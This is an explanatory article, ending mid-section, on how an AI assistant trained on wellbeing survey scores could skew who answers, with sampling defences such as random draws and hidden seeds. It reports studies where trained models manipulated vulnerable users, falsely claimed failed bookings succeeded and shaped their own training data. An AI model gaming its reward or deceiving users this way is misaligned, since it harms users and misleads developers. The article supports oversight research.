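# Study designs that keep survey sampling outside an AI system's control

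## How an AI system can come to influence who answers a survey

A wellbeing survey asks people how their lives are going, usually by having them give a rating on a numerical scale. Companies that build AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, have begun to survey their users this way, and some researchers want the results to help shape how the assistants behave. Every survey is at risk of respondent selection, a process that makes the people who answer differ from the people the survey should describe. For example, a hospital that surveys only patients who return for a check-up misses those who died or went elsewhere. This bias usually stays about the same from year to year, but it can grow when the answers are used to train an AI system. Any behaviour that brings in contented respondents or loses discontented ones raises the score, and training then strengthens that behaviour. Respondent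 selection that grows in this way is called optimized selection.

Survey statisticians and medical researchers developed most of the remedies long before AI assistants existed. They draw respondents at random, survey them on dates set in advance, follow up with people who do not reply, trace people who have left, or recruit a separate panel. Each remedy protects a different step between a person using the system and their answers entering the data.

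### Why developers ask users how they are

Clicks, time spent and thumbs-up ratings are easy to collect, but they record approval in the moment. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals used in training, and such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. In a later study, Anthropic researchers examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations for exchanges that could leave people less in charge of their own decisions. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the people affected at first rated those conversations positively.

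Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, attribute the problem to timing. A person who asks every week for reassurance about a romance may like each answer and still put off an honest look at the situation, which no rating of a single answer would show. OpenAI has moved partway towards this view. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company says that it does not judge success by time spent or clicks, that it is improving how it measures usefulness over the long term, and that it tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly.

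Conversation logs do not show what happens after a conversation ends. Anthropic gives this as its reason for asking people directly what they do with Claude's output and how they feel about it. Its newest such study, *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), relates the wellbeing of about 2,000 Claude users to how they use AI.

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written jointly with the MIT Media Lab, found that emotionally expressive use was concentrated in a small group of users. Averages over all users may not show that group's outcomes. A survey can look for such a group, but it can also lose most of the group's members without a visible drop in the number of replies.

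### From a survey answer to the assistant's behaviour

An assistant's policy is what it has been trained to do in each situation. Developers shape the policy partly by reinforcement learning. As OpenAI describes it, trainers give the model a prompt, the model writes responses, and the responses are rated using one or more signals. The model is then updated to make highly rated responses more likely. The rating is called the reward. In the April update, part of the reward came from thumbs-up data, and a wellbeing score could be used in the same way.

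Using follow-up surveys to train AI systems is so far mainly a proposal. Anderson and colleagues suggest that opt-in follow-ups, days or weeks after a conversation, could be used first for evaluation and then, where validated, for training. They accept that follow-ups can be biased and sparse. A single rating in June, for example, may have to account for fifty conversations in May. One of the options they list for handling this is to train a second model to predict a conversation's eventual outcome from its first part, and to use the predictions as a more frequent reward. But the second model would learn only from people who answered, so any selection among them would affect the reward for every conversation, including those with people who never saw a survey.

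Survey answers can also affect an AI system's behaviour without serving as a reward, by influencing which model the developer releases. In an A/B test, a developer gives different versions to different users, compares the scores and keeps the better version. OpenAI ran such a test before the April update. Users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and the company sided with them over some expert testers who thought its behaviour felt slightly off. An A/B test assigns people to versions at random, so the two groups start out alike, but the people still present when the scores are collected may differ between groups.

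*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example of how a model's influence on its own evaluation data can mislead. Two models each receive 100 routine requests to draft an email, and each produces a usable draft 90 times. Users who get an unusable draft stop, those who get a merely usable one bring another routine request, and those who get an excellent one try something harder. The better model writes 80 excellent first drafts and the weaker model writes 10, so the better model receives mostly hard requests in the second round. Its success rate in that round is 72.2%, against 83.3% for the weaker model. Over both rounds, the weaker model succeeds about 87% of the time and the better model about 81%, although the weaker model is no better at either kind of task. Li's example concerns which requests count towards the score, while a wellbeing survey raises the question of which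 people count, but in both cases the model helps determine the data later used to evaluate it.

An AI system can come to influence who answers a survey without understanding surveys or wanting anything from them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines an incentive without reference to intention. An incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would increase the system's performance, whether or not training finds it. A learner that optimizes only for the immediate response gains nothing from a user leaving next month, so the incentive stays hidden from it. The paper tested this in a simulated news recommender by adding an outer loop that trained several learners side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. At the same level of performance, recommenders trained this way changed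 the user base more. The simulation was built to allow such shifts, so the result doesn't show how common they are in real products, but it is relevant to wellbeing surveys in two ways. A company that tests candidate models against each other and keeps the winner is running a slow outer loop by hand. And a reward that arrives weeks later, which critics of the thumbs-up button ask for, can expose the incentive because the learner no longer optimizes only for the immediate response.

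### A running example and some terms

Suppose an assistant has 1,000,000 users, each of whom could rate their wellbeing from 0 to 10. Eighty per cent are doing well, with a mean rating of 7, and 20% are doing badly, with a mean of 2. Within each group the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. The true mean is then

0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.0.

The overall variance is the variance within the groups plus the variance between them, 1.5² + 0.8 × 0.2 × (7 − 2)² = 2.25 + 4 = 6.25, so the standard deviation is 2.5. The figures are invented, and real wellbeing does not divide into such distinct groups, but the proportions are plausible. In the first round of Anthropic's study, about 70% of participants said their lives were going well or very well, according to News' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026).

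To estimate the 6.0 without questioning a million people, the developer uses a sampling frame, the list from which it will draw the people it invites to take part. Each person's invitation probability is their chance of being invited, fixed before the draw. A nonresponder is someone who is invited but doesn't answer, and the general problem is called nonresponse. Some surveys question the same people in several rounds, or waves, and attrition is the loss of people between the first wave and later ones. A lapsed user is someone who was on the frame at the start but has since stopped using the product.

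### Five steps from user to data point

A user counts in the results only if they are on the sampling frame, the developer invites them, the question reaches them at some particular moment, they answer it, and the developer can still reach them for any later waves.

An AI assistant can affect a survey's sampling frame, the list from which respondents are drawn, by influencing who keeps using it. If the frame is every account active in the past 30 days, it leaves out people who gave up on the assistant before then. For example, a man with debts asks for help on three evenings, gets generic advice and stops opening the app. Six weeks later he is not on the list, and the mean score of the remaining users is slightly higher without him. Krueger and colleagues describe a similar effect in media, where an outlet that publishes inflammatory material may attract readers with extreme views and alienate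 moderate ones, and a recommendation system may record the change as better performance. Users may also leave because the assistant helped them. OpenAI says that less time in the product often means that it worked. An assistant that solves people's problems could therefore lose satisfied users from the frame and score worse.

An AI system can also influence who is invited to take a survey. Suppose the app displays the survey at the end of any conversation longer than twenty messages. If the assistant chats at length with cheerful users but gives distressed users a brief reply and a helpline number, most invitations will go to cheerful users. The brief reply may be the right response, but it still keeps distressed users out of the survey.

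The timing of a survey matters because the same person may give a 6 on a dull Tuesday and an 8 just after finishing a job application with the assistant's help. If the survey appears whenever a task ends well, it samples people's better hours, and a policy that ends conversations warmly will produce more of those hours to sample. The survey also misses users who stay away from the app during a bad week, much as a questionnaire handed out at the last session of psychotherapy misses clients who dropped out.

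An AI system can also affect who chooses to answer after being invited. Users who feel warmly towards the assistant may reply as a favour, while those it has annoyed dismiss the request. A survey answered mainly by devoted users would underrepresent harm. The number of people who don't answer can be very large. In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview about their hopes and concerns regarding AI, and 80,508 people took part. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, cites estimates of 18 to 30 million Claude users. Those estimates come from a different month and count users rather than accounts, but they suggest that well under 1% of the people invited took part. The interviewer was a version of Claude, so the assistant's own manner could also have affected who stayed to the end. Unhappy users can also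 be more willing to answer. Mills Rodrigo describes the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that has gathered almost 450 accounts of delusional episodes linked to chatbots. These accounts overrepresent harm because people submit them themselves.

Finally, an AI system can influence which users stay reachable for a follow-up survey. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. Diario TI's *Anthropic*, a Spanish-language news report on the study, gives the completion rate as 28% and notes that people who had cut down their use of Claude dropped out more often. The data therefore overrepresent people who kept using it. It is hard to judge how much this distorts the findings. A News reports no significant change in life satisfaction among the 624. It also reports almost no relationship between the amount of use and wellbeing in the study, which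 suggests that the distortion is small. But people who give up an assistant after a bad experience differ from people who never used it much, and the second wave contains few answers from those who gave it up. This kind of attrition occurs even when the system isn't trained on the survey answers. If it were, a policy that drove unhappy users away between March and September would earn a higher score in September.

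Each step has a design whose main purpose is to protect it.

| Step | Design | What it takes out of the system's reach |
|---|---|---|
| On the frame | External panel: someone other than the developer recruits and questions the participants, without using the product | Which people are on the list at all |
| Invited | Random invitation with known probabilities | Which people on the list receive a request |
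| Asked at a certain moment | Fixed follow-up dates | Whether the question arrives at a flattering time |
| Answering | Two-phase sampling: a random subsample of nonresponders gets a second, more determined approach | Whether silence removes a person from the results |
| Still reachable | Tracing by email, post or telephone | Whether leaving the product means leaving the survey |

A design that protects one step leaves the others unchanged. For example, randomly inviting people from a list of active accounts does not help the man with debts.

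### Who answers and what they answer

Suppose the score in the running example rises from 6.0 to 6.5. This could happen without any change in people's lives if those doing badly fall from 20% of respondents to 10%, since 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.5. It could also happen if the respondents are as representative as before and their ratings rise by half a point on average. Only the first case is respondent selection. Krueger and colleagues make the same distinction for recommendation systems, separating a change in the user base (called covariate shift in machine learning) from a change in a given user's interests (concept shift).

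Sampling designs address who answers a survey. If they work, a rise in the score has to come from a change in what people say. The assistant may have helped people sleep better or mend a friendship, as intended. Or it may have got them used to describing an unhappy life in cheerful terms, which even a perfect random sample with no nonresponse would record as an improvement. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab give a related warning that self-reports may not capture what people truly feel.

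The timing of a survey affects both who is available to reply and what mood they are in. Fixed dates stop the system from choosing when to ask, but it could still flatter people every day so that they are in a good mood whenever the survey arrives. Detecting this requires other evidence, such as established questionnaires or outcomes specific to the decision a person faced, both of which Anderson and colleagues recommend. Anthropic's study used questions the company designed itself, which Diario TI lists among the study's limitations because they had not been validated as scales.

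## How far selection can move a wellbeing score

Suppose the developer in the running example invites all 1,000,000 users to rate their wellbeing. Of the 800,000 who are doing well, 40% answer. Of the 200,000 who are doing badly, 10% answer. The survey then collects 320,000 ratings with a mean of 7 and 20,000 with a mean of 2, and the average is

(320,000 × 7 + 20,000 × 2) / 340,000 = 6.71.

The true mean wellbeing score is 6.0. The survey overstates it by 0.71 points, even though every respondent answered truthfully, because people doing badly make up 20% of users but only 6% of respondents.

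### The bias of a respondent mean

The size of this error follows from a short calculation that works for any survey. Give each user a score y and a probability p of answering. The expected number of answers is the sum of all the p's, and the expected total of the scores received is the sum of all the products p × y. The mean among respondents is therefore close to mean(p × y) / mean(p). Subtracting the true mean gives the bias:

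bias = [mean(p × y) − mean(p) × mean(y)] / mean(p) = cov(p, y) / mean(p).

The numerator is the covariance of response probability and score, which is positive when people with higher scores are more likely to answer. In the example, mean(p) is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. If a person's chance of answering depends only on their group, mean(p × y) is 0.8 × 0.4 × 7 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 2 = 2.28. The covariance is 2.28 − 0.34 × 6.0 = 0.24, and dividing it by mean(p) gives 0.24 / 0.34 = 0.71, as before.

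A low response rate biases a wellbeing score only if users' likelihood of answering is correlated with their scores. If one user in a hundred answers at every score level, the covariance between answering and score is zero, and so is the bias. But the bias equals this covariance divided by the response rate, so when the rate is low, even a small covariance can produce a large bias.

Bias can grow even as the response rate rises. Suppose a friendlier invitation raises the response rate among those doing well from 40% to 60% and leaves the other group's at 10%. The overall rate rises from 34% to 50%, but the mean score among respondents rises from 6.71 to 6.80, further from the true mean.

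### What a large sample is worth

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrites the same error as a product of three factors:

error = r × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

Here f is the share of the population that answers, and σ is the standard deviation of scores in the whole population. Meng calls r the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's score and whether they answered, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The formula follows from the one above because a covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations, and a yes-or-no variable with mean f has a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that standard deviation by f gives the middle factor.

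Using actual answers in place of probabilities makes the equation exact. It then holds for any sample, however it was collected, provided the recorded answers can be trusted. In the running example, r is 0.24 / (0.474 × 2.5) = 0.203, and 0.203 × 1.393 × 2.5 again gives 0.71.

If a simple random sample is drawn from a population of N people and everyone sampled answers, r differs from zero only by chance, and its typical size is 1/√(N − 1). For a million users, that is 0.001. In the example, r is 0.203, about 200 times larger, so the error is also about 200 times the typical error of a random sample of the same size.

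The identity also gives an effective sample size, the number of randomly drawn people, all of whom answer, that would estimate the mean equally well. A random sample of n people has a mean squared error of about σ²/n. Setting this equal to the square of the error above and solving for n gives

effective sample size = (f / (1 − f)) / r².

In the running example, the effective sample size is (0.34 / 0.66) / 0.0411, or about 13. The developer's 340,000 answers estimate the mean about as well as 13 random ones would. The usual margin of error, which accounts only for the number of answers, would be ±0.006. Survey reports often use the term "effective sample size" for a different quantity. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that the traditional version, from statistician Leslie Kish, adjusts for uneven weighting of the answers but ignores any remaining selection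 bias.

Elections make it possible to check whether losses this extreme are real, because the true result comes out afterwards. For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng found an r of about −0.005 between answering a large survey and supporting Donald Trump. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be worth about 400 random ones. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis on a 2024 survey of 60,000 adults whose organizers had picked respondents to match the population on characteristics such as gender and race. Among confirmed voters, r was still −0.003. The state samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, and each was worth between 12 and 22 random answers. The largest, from Texas, was worth 19.

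An election result shows how far off the polls were, but no later count reveals everyone's true wellbeing score. Meng notes that r cannot be estimated from the sample alone, because it contains no non-respondents to compare with the people who answered. A developer can calculate how far off the score would be if every non-respondent had given the lowest or the highest rating, but these worst-case bounds are usually very wide. Narrowing them requires information from outside the pool of willing respondents.

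### Eighty thousand volunteers

*What 81,000 people want from AI* is based on interviews that Anthropic conducted in December 2025 with a very large opt-in sample of users, covering 159 countries and 70 languages. Anthropic believes it is the largest qualitative study ever conducted.

Estimates of Claude's user base range widely enough to include 20 million. If 80,000 of 20 million users volunteer, the fraction f is 0.004. If r is 0.005, the effective sample size is then 0.004016 / 0.000025, or about 160. For a wellbeing rating with a standard deviation of 2.5, the error would be 0.2 points.

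In the running example, a correlation of 0.005 means that 42 in every 10,000 people doing well take part, against 32 in every 10,000 doing badly. A gap of that size between contented and discontented customers would not be surprising. The correlation looks small because so few people take part. Meng shows that the possible range of r narrows as f approaches zero, and here r could not exceed about 0.025 even if nobody doing badly took part.

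The r in Anthropic's study is unknown and would differ between questions. With an r of 0.001, the interviews would be about as informative as 4,000 random ones; with an r of 0.01, about 40. The study reports that 67% of interviewees were positive about AI on balance. The conventional margin of error on that figure is about 0.3 percentage points, but an r of 0.005 would make it wrong by nearly 4 points.

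Anthropic acknowledges that its interviewees were active users who had already found enough value in Claude to keep using it, and that asking about hopes before concerns may have tilted the conversations towards the positive. A day after publication, it also corrected its report's statement that 67% of people view AI positively to say that 67% of interviewees expressed positive sentiment.

Much of the study's value doesn't depend on r. The interviews include people who learned to program with Claude's help, and one who neglected a friend to talk to Claude and lost the friendship. These accounts show that such things happen, regardless of who didn't respond. The accuracy of percentages and averages does depend on r, and a reward for training an assistant would be an average. The interviews didn't provide such an average because they covered hopes and fears, leaving wellbeing for Anthropic's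 later two-wave study.

### A correlation that training can raise

Analysts can often tolerate a steady bias. Suppose everyone in the running example becomes half a point happier while the response rates stay at 40% and 10%. The survey's reading rises from 6.71 to 7.21, so the level is still wrong but the change is correct. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to critics of two very large surveys on COVID-19 vaccination, similarly argues that the data defect correlation cannot determine whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends.

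If r is stable, it can be used to correct a survey. Chooi tested this after the 2024 election by correcting that year's survey with the average correlation from 2016. The typical error in Trump's estimated state vote shares fell from 13 percentage points to 5. The correction doesn't require results from the election it is applied to. Chooi adds that it probably worked because the correlations in the two years were similar, and that it might fail if the survey changed how it chose people.

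Training an assistant on its survey score undermines both uses, because r then depends on how the assistant behaves. Losing a respondent who would have answered 2 raises the survey mean as much as lifting that person's rating to the average of everyone else who answered, which is 6.71 in the example. Helping someone that much might take years, if an assistant could do it at all, but a cold or useless reply can put them off answering within a minute. The table shows how high the survey mean could rise if the response rate stayed at 40% among people doing well and the assistant's behaviour changed only the rate among people doing badly. The true mean is 6.0 in every row.

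| Response rate, doing badly | Overall response rate | Mean of respondents | r | Worth in random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 6.00 | about 0 | 400,000 |
| 20% | 36% | 6.44 | 0.13 | 32 |
| 10% | 34% | 6.71 | 0.20 | 13 |
| 5% | 33% | 6.85 | 0.24 | 9 |
| 0% | 32% | 7.00 | 0.27 | 6 |

The score rises by a full point while the overall response rate drops from 40% to 32%. The rate changes by only two percentage points from the third row to the last, so tracking it would give little warning. The score could also rise above 7.00, since ratings vary among those doing well and selection could favour the happiest of them.

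Ordinary training could teach an assistant to raise its score by influencing which users answer the survey. Reinforcement learning commonly compares each reward with a baseline, such as the average reward, and makes behaviour more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. Suppose the developer leaves unanswered surveys out of the data. When a distressed user gets a reply and later gives a below-average score of 2, training makes that kind of reply less likely. When a distressed user gets a different reply and never answers, training has no effect on that kind of reply. Over many such users, the assistant shifts toward replies that make distressed users less likely to answer. It also shifts toward replies that keep contented users answering, because their scores are above average and unanswered surveys reinforce nothing.

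How the developer treats non-responses therefore matters a lot. Counting them as zeros would make even a rating of 2 better than no response, but it would also reward an assistant for pestering people until they answer. A better choice is to compare each rating with a prediction for that user. A 2 from someone expected to give a 2 then counts as neutral, which removes most of the incentive to lose that person. However, a prediction based on earlier respondents will reflect any bias in how they were selected. The comparison also doesn't correct for the possibility that a person answers on good days and ignores the survey on bad ones.

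Selection can bias an A/B test too. Suppose the developer gives an old and a new version of the assistant to 100,000 users each, with the same mix of people as in the running example, and neither version affects anyone's wellbeing. With the old version, 32,000 contented and 2,000 discontented users answer. The new version annoys discontented users slightly more, so only 1,600 of them answer. Losing those 400 answers out of 34,000 raises the mean from 6.71 to 6.76. The gap of 0.056 is almost four times its standard error, so the developer would conclude with great confidence that the new version makes people happier.

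### Evidence from AI systems

The nearest experimental evidence comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers repeatedly trained a small Llama 3 model on positive and negative feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users discussed their problems with the model as if with a therapist. The researchers made a minority of users "gameable", meaning that they gave good feedback when the model encouraged harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them from cues in their background and encourage their harmful habits, while it gave the others suitable advice. The result held when the gameable users' descriptions did not call them gullible.

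The change hardly showed on standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity, where the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as before training. This matters for surveys because it shows that training can make a model treat one user in fifty differently without moving the averages a developer would check. In the running example, people doing badly are one user in five, and many of them would say so in conversation.

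Another setting in the study is closer to respondent selection. The model tried to book tickets for users, but the booking tool failed, and users who heard about the failure tended to give bad feedback. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip so that they had no failed booking to complain about. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When the researchers used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the false claims stopped, but the filter missed the attempts to talk users out of trips, and the model learned to do that instead.

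These findings come from simulated users whose feedback followed rules the researchers wrote. The researchers ran no experiments with real people, which they say would have been costly and possibly unethical. The study examined how users rate but did not test whether a policy could change who replies. It also offers little evidence on delayed rewards. In exploratory runs with conversations of up to ten steps, training was unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase much beyond what one or two steps produced. A survey that arrives six weeks later would be harder still to learn from. The researchers expect manipulation over long horizons to become more effective as training methods improve, but they did not show this.

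*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict whether a user would give a response a thumbs-up, and found that users typically do so at the end of a conversation, where flattery and phrases such as "have a good night" are common. Users also tended to skip the button when the assistant asked a clarifying question and press it once they had a concrete answer. The balance of positive and negative ratings also differed between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a prediction model could score well based on the topic alone, regardless of the quality of the response.

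These patterns all arise because users choose when to rate. The team concluded that such signals were unsuitable for direct optimization by reinforcement learning, and used them only as an extra score when ranking candidate responses for a training set. This engineering judgement deserves some weight because the team had access to millions of real conversations, but the paper gives no figures for how strongly thumbs-up ratings cluster at the end.

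The same paper gives an example of optimizing a model too hard against a learned measure of success. For version 12, a reward model trained on user traffic preferred the new responses to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range. A reward model trained on internal conversations preferred them only 43.7% of the time, a warning sign that the first reward model could not provide. In the live test, average engagement per active user fell by 2.9%.

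A metric's definition can also introduce selection. Meta's "engagement depth" is an average over only the users who engaged at all during the test week. A model that drove away casual users would raise it without anyone engaging more, just as losing unhappy respondents raises a wellbeing mean. Meta reports it together with "engagement breadth", which counts everyone assigned to the test and would fall if people left. A wellbeing survey needs a similar companion figure, with everyone invited in the denominator.

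*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studies another way a model can shape its own training data. Developers often train a model by asking judges which of two of its responses is better. The researchers first trained a model so that its better responses tended to contain the word "AI". The judge, mostly another language model, chose on quality and did not favour the word itself, but the responses it preferred often contained "AI". Only the preferred response contained the word in 41% of the pairs, compared with 0.12% where only the rejected response did. A human survey found a similar imbalance. After further training on these preferences, the share of responses containing "AI" rose from 19% to 100%.

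The experiment concerns which responses people compare, not which people answer, but it measures how strongly training can amplify a correlation that no judge intended to reward. A weak link between quality and the word tripled the word's frequency, from 11% to 33%, when the system picked the best of 16 responses. When the authors removed the link, the frequency did not rise. The effect persisted when they replaced the reward model with independent ones that had no preference for the word, because better responses were still more likely to contain it. By analogy, an unbiased questionnaire would not protect a wellbeing score if the assistant's behaviour had already created a correlation between being content and answering. However, the authors created the initial correlation on purpose and leave open whether one would arise by itself in normal training.

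No published experiment shows a deployed model learning to choose who answers a survey. This is weak evidence that it would not happen, because training on follow-up surveys is still mostly a proposal and developers have had few chances to observe it.

### Car dealers and their customers

People whose pay depends on survey scores have had many opportunities to influence them. Car manufacturers in the United States survey buyers about the dealership that sold them the car, and pay dealers partly on the results. According to figures from the car website TrueDelta, reported in the market-research magazine Quirk's, 28% of buyers said the dealership had asked them for perfect scores, and 36% said staff had asked them to let the dealership deal with any problems rather than report them. Quirk's remarks that some would call this manipulation and others good customer service. The same question would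 arise if an AI assistant tried hard to settle complaints just before a survey.

WardsAuto's *Dealers Unhappy With Satisfaction Surveys* quotes a dealer named Corder, whose group is based in Henderson, Nevada. He says that when some dealerships know a customer is unhappy, an employee deliberately enters a wrong address on the manufacturer's paperwork so the survey never reaches the customer. Corder says his own group doesn't do this. This is one dealer's word about his competitors, so we can't tell from it how common the practice is. But it is a clear example of how selecting respondents can raise a score even when every returned survey is honest.

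Subaru sued one of its southern Californian dealerships over a bolder version. According to LAist, salesmen allegedly had hundreds of surveys sent to their own email addresses and gave themselves top marks. An account of the complaint on an industry forum, DealerElite's *did store falsify customer surveys*, puts the number at 224 in 2014. Employees allegedly supplied these addresses when a customer's documents had no valid email address, and the dealership allegedly collected bonuses it had not earned. The allegations concern invented answers as well as missing ones. In both cases, though, the manufacturer sent its surveys to contacts supplied by the dealership whose bonus depended on the replies.

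## Choosing at random whom to invite

American hospitals have as much reason as car dealers to care who fills in a survey. Scores on HCAHPS, the national survey of hospital patients, have affected hospital payments since 2012, according to *Hospital CAHPS (HCAHPS)* by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the survey. But most hospitals have no say in which patients receive the questionnaire. They give a survey firm a list of discharged patients, and the firm draws names at random. CMS's *Introduction to HCAHPS Survey Training* (2026) reports that 18 approved firms carried out 99.98% of the surveys in the second quarter of 2025. Another 18 hospitals surveyed their own patients. The scores published in April 2026 are based on about 2.32 million completed questionnaires.

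A developer can put the same distance between an AI assistant and the people who rate their wellbeing.

### How to run the draw

The developer first freezes the sampling frame by copying the list of users on a date set in advance and leaving that copy unchanged. If it does this on 1 March, someone who gives up on the assistant on 10 March is still on the list.

The rules for leaving people off the frame must also be set beforehand. HCAHPS covers adults who spent at least one night in hospital for a non-psychiatric condition and were alive at discharge. Survey firms then remove prisoners, patients who asked for no publicity, people with a foreign home address, those discharged to a hospice or nursing home, and anyone whom state rules exclude. They also remove duplicates, such as a second patient from the same household. Some hospitals remove excluded patients before handing over the list.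 According to Fields Research's *Roles and Responsibilities*, a survey firm's guide for its clients, these hospitals must report the month's total discharges and the number of patients excluded for each reason. These counts would expose a sudden rise in "no publicity" patients, but not the car dealers' trick of writing down a wrong address.

Next, the developer sets the invitation probabilities. The simplest choice is to give everyone an equal chance, such as 1%, which means 10,000 invitations in the running example. CMS has hospitals work backwards from the number of completed questionnaires they need to the number of people to sample. It wants 300 a year and aims for 335 to be safe. If 17% of discharged patients are ineligible and 26% of the rest answer, a hospital has to sample 335 / (0.83 × 0.26), or about 1,550 discharges a year.

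Inviting all 1,000,000 users would also prevent the assistant from choosing who gets a request, and CMS counts a survey of every eligible patient as a random sample. But the answers would be as biased as those from a smaller random sample. At the earlier response rates, 10,000 random invitations bring in about 3,400 answers, with the same mean of 6.71 as a million invitations. The smaller survey leaves 990,000 people undisturbed, and the developer can spend the savings on reaching people who didn't answer.

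A program draws the sample using random-looking numbers generated from a starting number called the seed. The same seed applied to the same list always picks the same people, so an auditor can repeat the draw later. But anyone who has the seed and the list can work out in advance who will be invited. The training team should therefore not hold the seed, and no system that the model can read should store it. An internal audit office or an outside survey firm could keep it instead.

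Whoever holds the seed could still cheat by trying many seeds and choosing the sample that looks happiest. With 1,000 people per sample, the standard error of the mean is 2.5 / √1,000, or 0.08. The best of 1,000 samples would typically be a little over three standard errors above the true mean, a gain of about 0.26 points. Getting the whole gain would require knowing everyone's rating beforehand, but conversation logs allow rough guesses, and guesses that correlate at 0.5 with the real ratings would yield half the gain.

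Publishing a commitment prevents this. Before the developer freezes the frame, the keeper picks a long random number as the seed and publishes its cryptographic hash, a fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the number. The keeper reveals the seed after the survey closes. An auditor with access to the frame can then check that the seed matches the hash and reproduce the sample.

The keeper should also log the draw, including the frozen frame, the exclusions, the invitation probabilities, the program and the people it selected. CMS requires survey firms to keep the HCAHPS frame for at least three years. CMS's *Home Health Care CAHPS Survey Protocols and Guidelines Manual*, which covers a related survey, tells firms to document all their sampling because officials check each firm's sampling procedures and records during calls or visits.

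Finally, the developer sends every invitation, even if enough answers come in early. HCAHPS firms must not stop at 300 completed questionnaires. They must finish all planned attempts to contact each patient and submit data on the whole sample. Stopping early would favour people who reply quickly, and if staff could choose which invitations to send, they could skip a user who had just complained.

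Hospitals may tell patients that they might receive a questionnaire and encourage them to complete it. They must not offer incentives, try to influence the answers or show patients the questionnaire before discharge. An AI assistant needs similar limits. For example, it shouldn't mention an upcoming survey at the end of a pleasant conversation.

### Surveys that run all year

A company that surveys continuously can divide its users into random groups once, then invite one group after another. Google began developing its Happiness Tracking Surveys in 2006 to measure satisfaction with its products. *HaTS*, a 2014 account of the method by Müller and Sedley, explains that Google randomly divides a product's users into groups for the weeks of the year. To avoid survey fatigue, nobody is invited again for 12 weeks, so at most about 8% of users can be invited in any given week. Google aims for 400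 or 1,000 answers per period, which give margins of error of about 5 and 3 percentage points.

*Scalable Online Survey Framework* (Duan, Weng and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar system at LinkedIn. A formula turns each member's ID and a fixed code into a number between 0 and 100, which places the member in one of well over 90 groups. The general email survey goes to the next group each day, so at least 90 days pass before anyone's turn comes again.

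LinkedIn's groups are random, but anyone who knows the code can calculate months ahead when a given member will receive the survey. This matters little when no system learns from the answers. A developer that trains an assistant on the answers would have to keep the code secret, as it would a random seed, and replace it from time to time.

### Inviting some users more often than others

If everyone has an equal chance of being invited, too few answers may come from a small group that the developer particularly wants to understand. Suppose 100,000 of the million users are heavy users, and 38% of them are doing badly, compared with 18% of everyone else. To hear from more of them, the developer gives heavy users five times the usual chance of an invitation.

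| Group | Users | True mean | Invitation probability | Invited | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 100,000 | 5.1 | 5% | 5,000 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 900,000 | 6.1 | 1% | 9,000 | 100 |

Suppose for now that everyone invited answers. The plain average of the 14,000 ratings is 5.74, which is too low because heavy users make up more than a third of the sample but only a tenth of all users. The remedy is to weight each answer by the inverse of the person's invitation probability. A heavy user invited with a probability of 5% stands for 1 / 0.05 = 20 users, and anyone else stands for 100. The weighted mean is

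(5,000 × 20 × 5.1 + 9,000 × 100 × 6.1) / 1,000,000 = 6.0.

Dividing each sampled person's score by their invitation probability, then adding the results, gives the true total on average, provided every probability is above zero. Someone with score y and invitation probability a enters the sample with probability a and then counts as y / a, so on average they add a × y / a = y to the total. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It cannot account for people whose probability is zero, because they never enter the sample.

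Unequal weights make the overall mean less precise. Kish's formula divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights, and it shows that the 14,000 answers give a mean about as precise as 10,900 equally weighted ones would. But the developer hears from 5,000 heavy users instead of 1,000, which cuts the standard error of their mean by more than half. CMS allows hospitals to sample some wards at higher rates than others, but only if it has approved the plan and receives the information it needs to weight the results. In one of its examples, a hospital samples ten patients each from wards with 20, 40 and 100 eligible discharges, so their answers need weights of 2, 4 and 10.

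The probabilities also change when surveys select some of the same people. LinkedIn sends each member at most one survey about a specific product experience every 30 days. If two such surveys select the same member, LinkedIn picks one at random, with a higher chance for the survey that selected fewer people. Suppose a wellbeing survey selects 300 people and a survey about a new feature selects 100. Someone selected for both gets the wellbeing survey with probability 100 / 400, or one in four. If they get it, their answer counts four times as much as that of someone selected only for the wellbeing survey. Without this correction, the wellbeing score would underrepresent people who use the new feature.

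### What a random draw takes out of the system's reach

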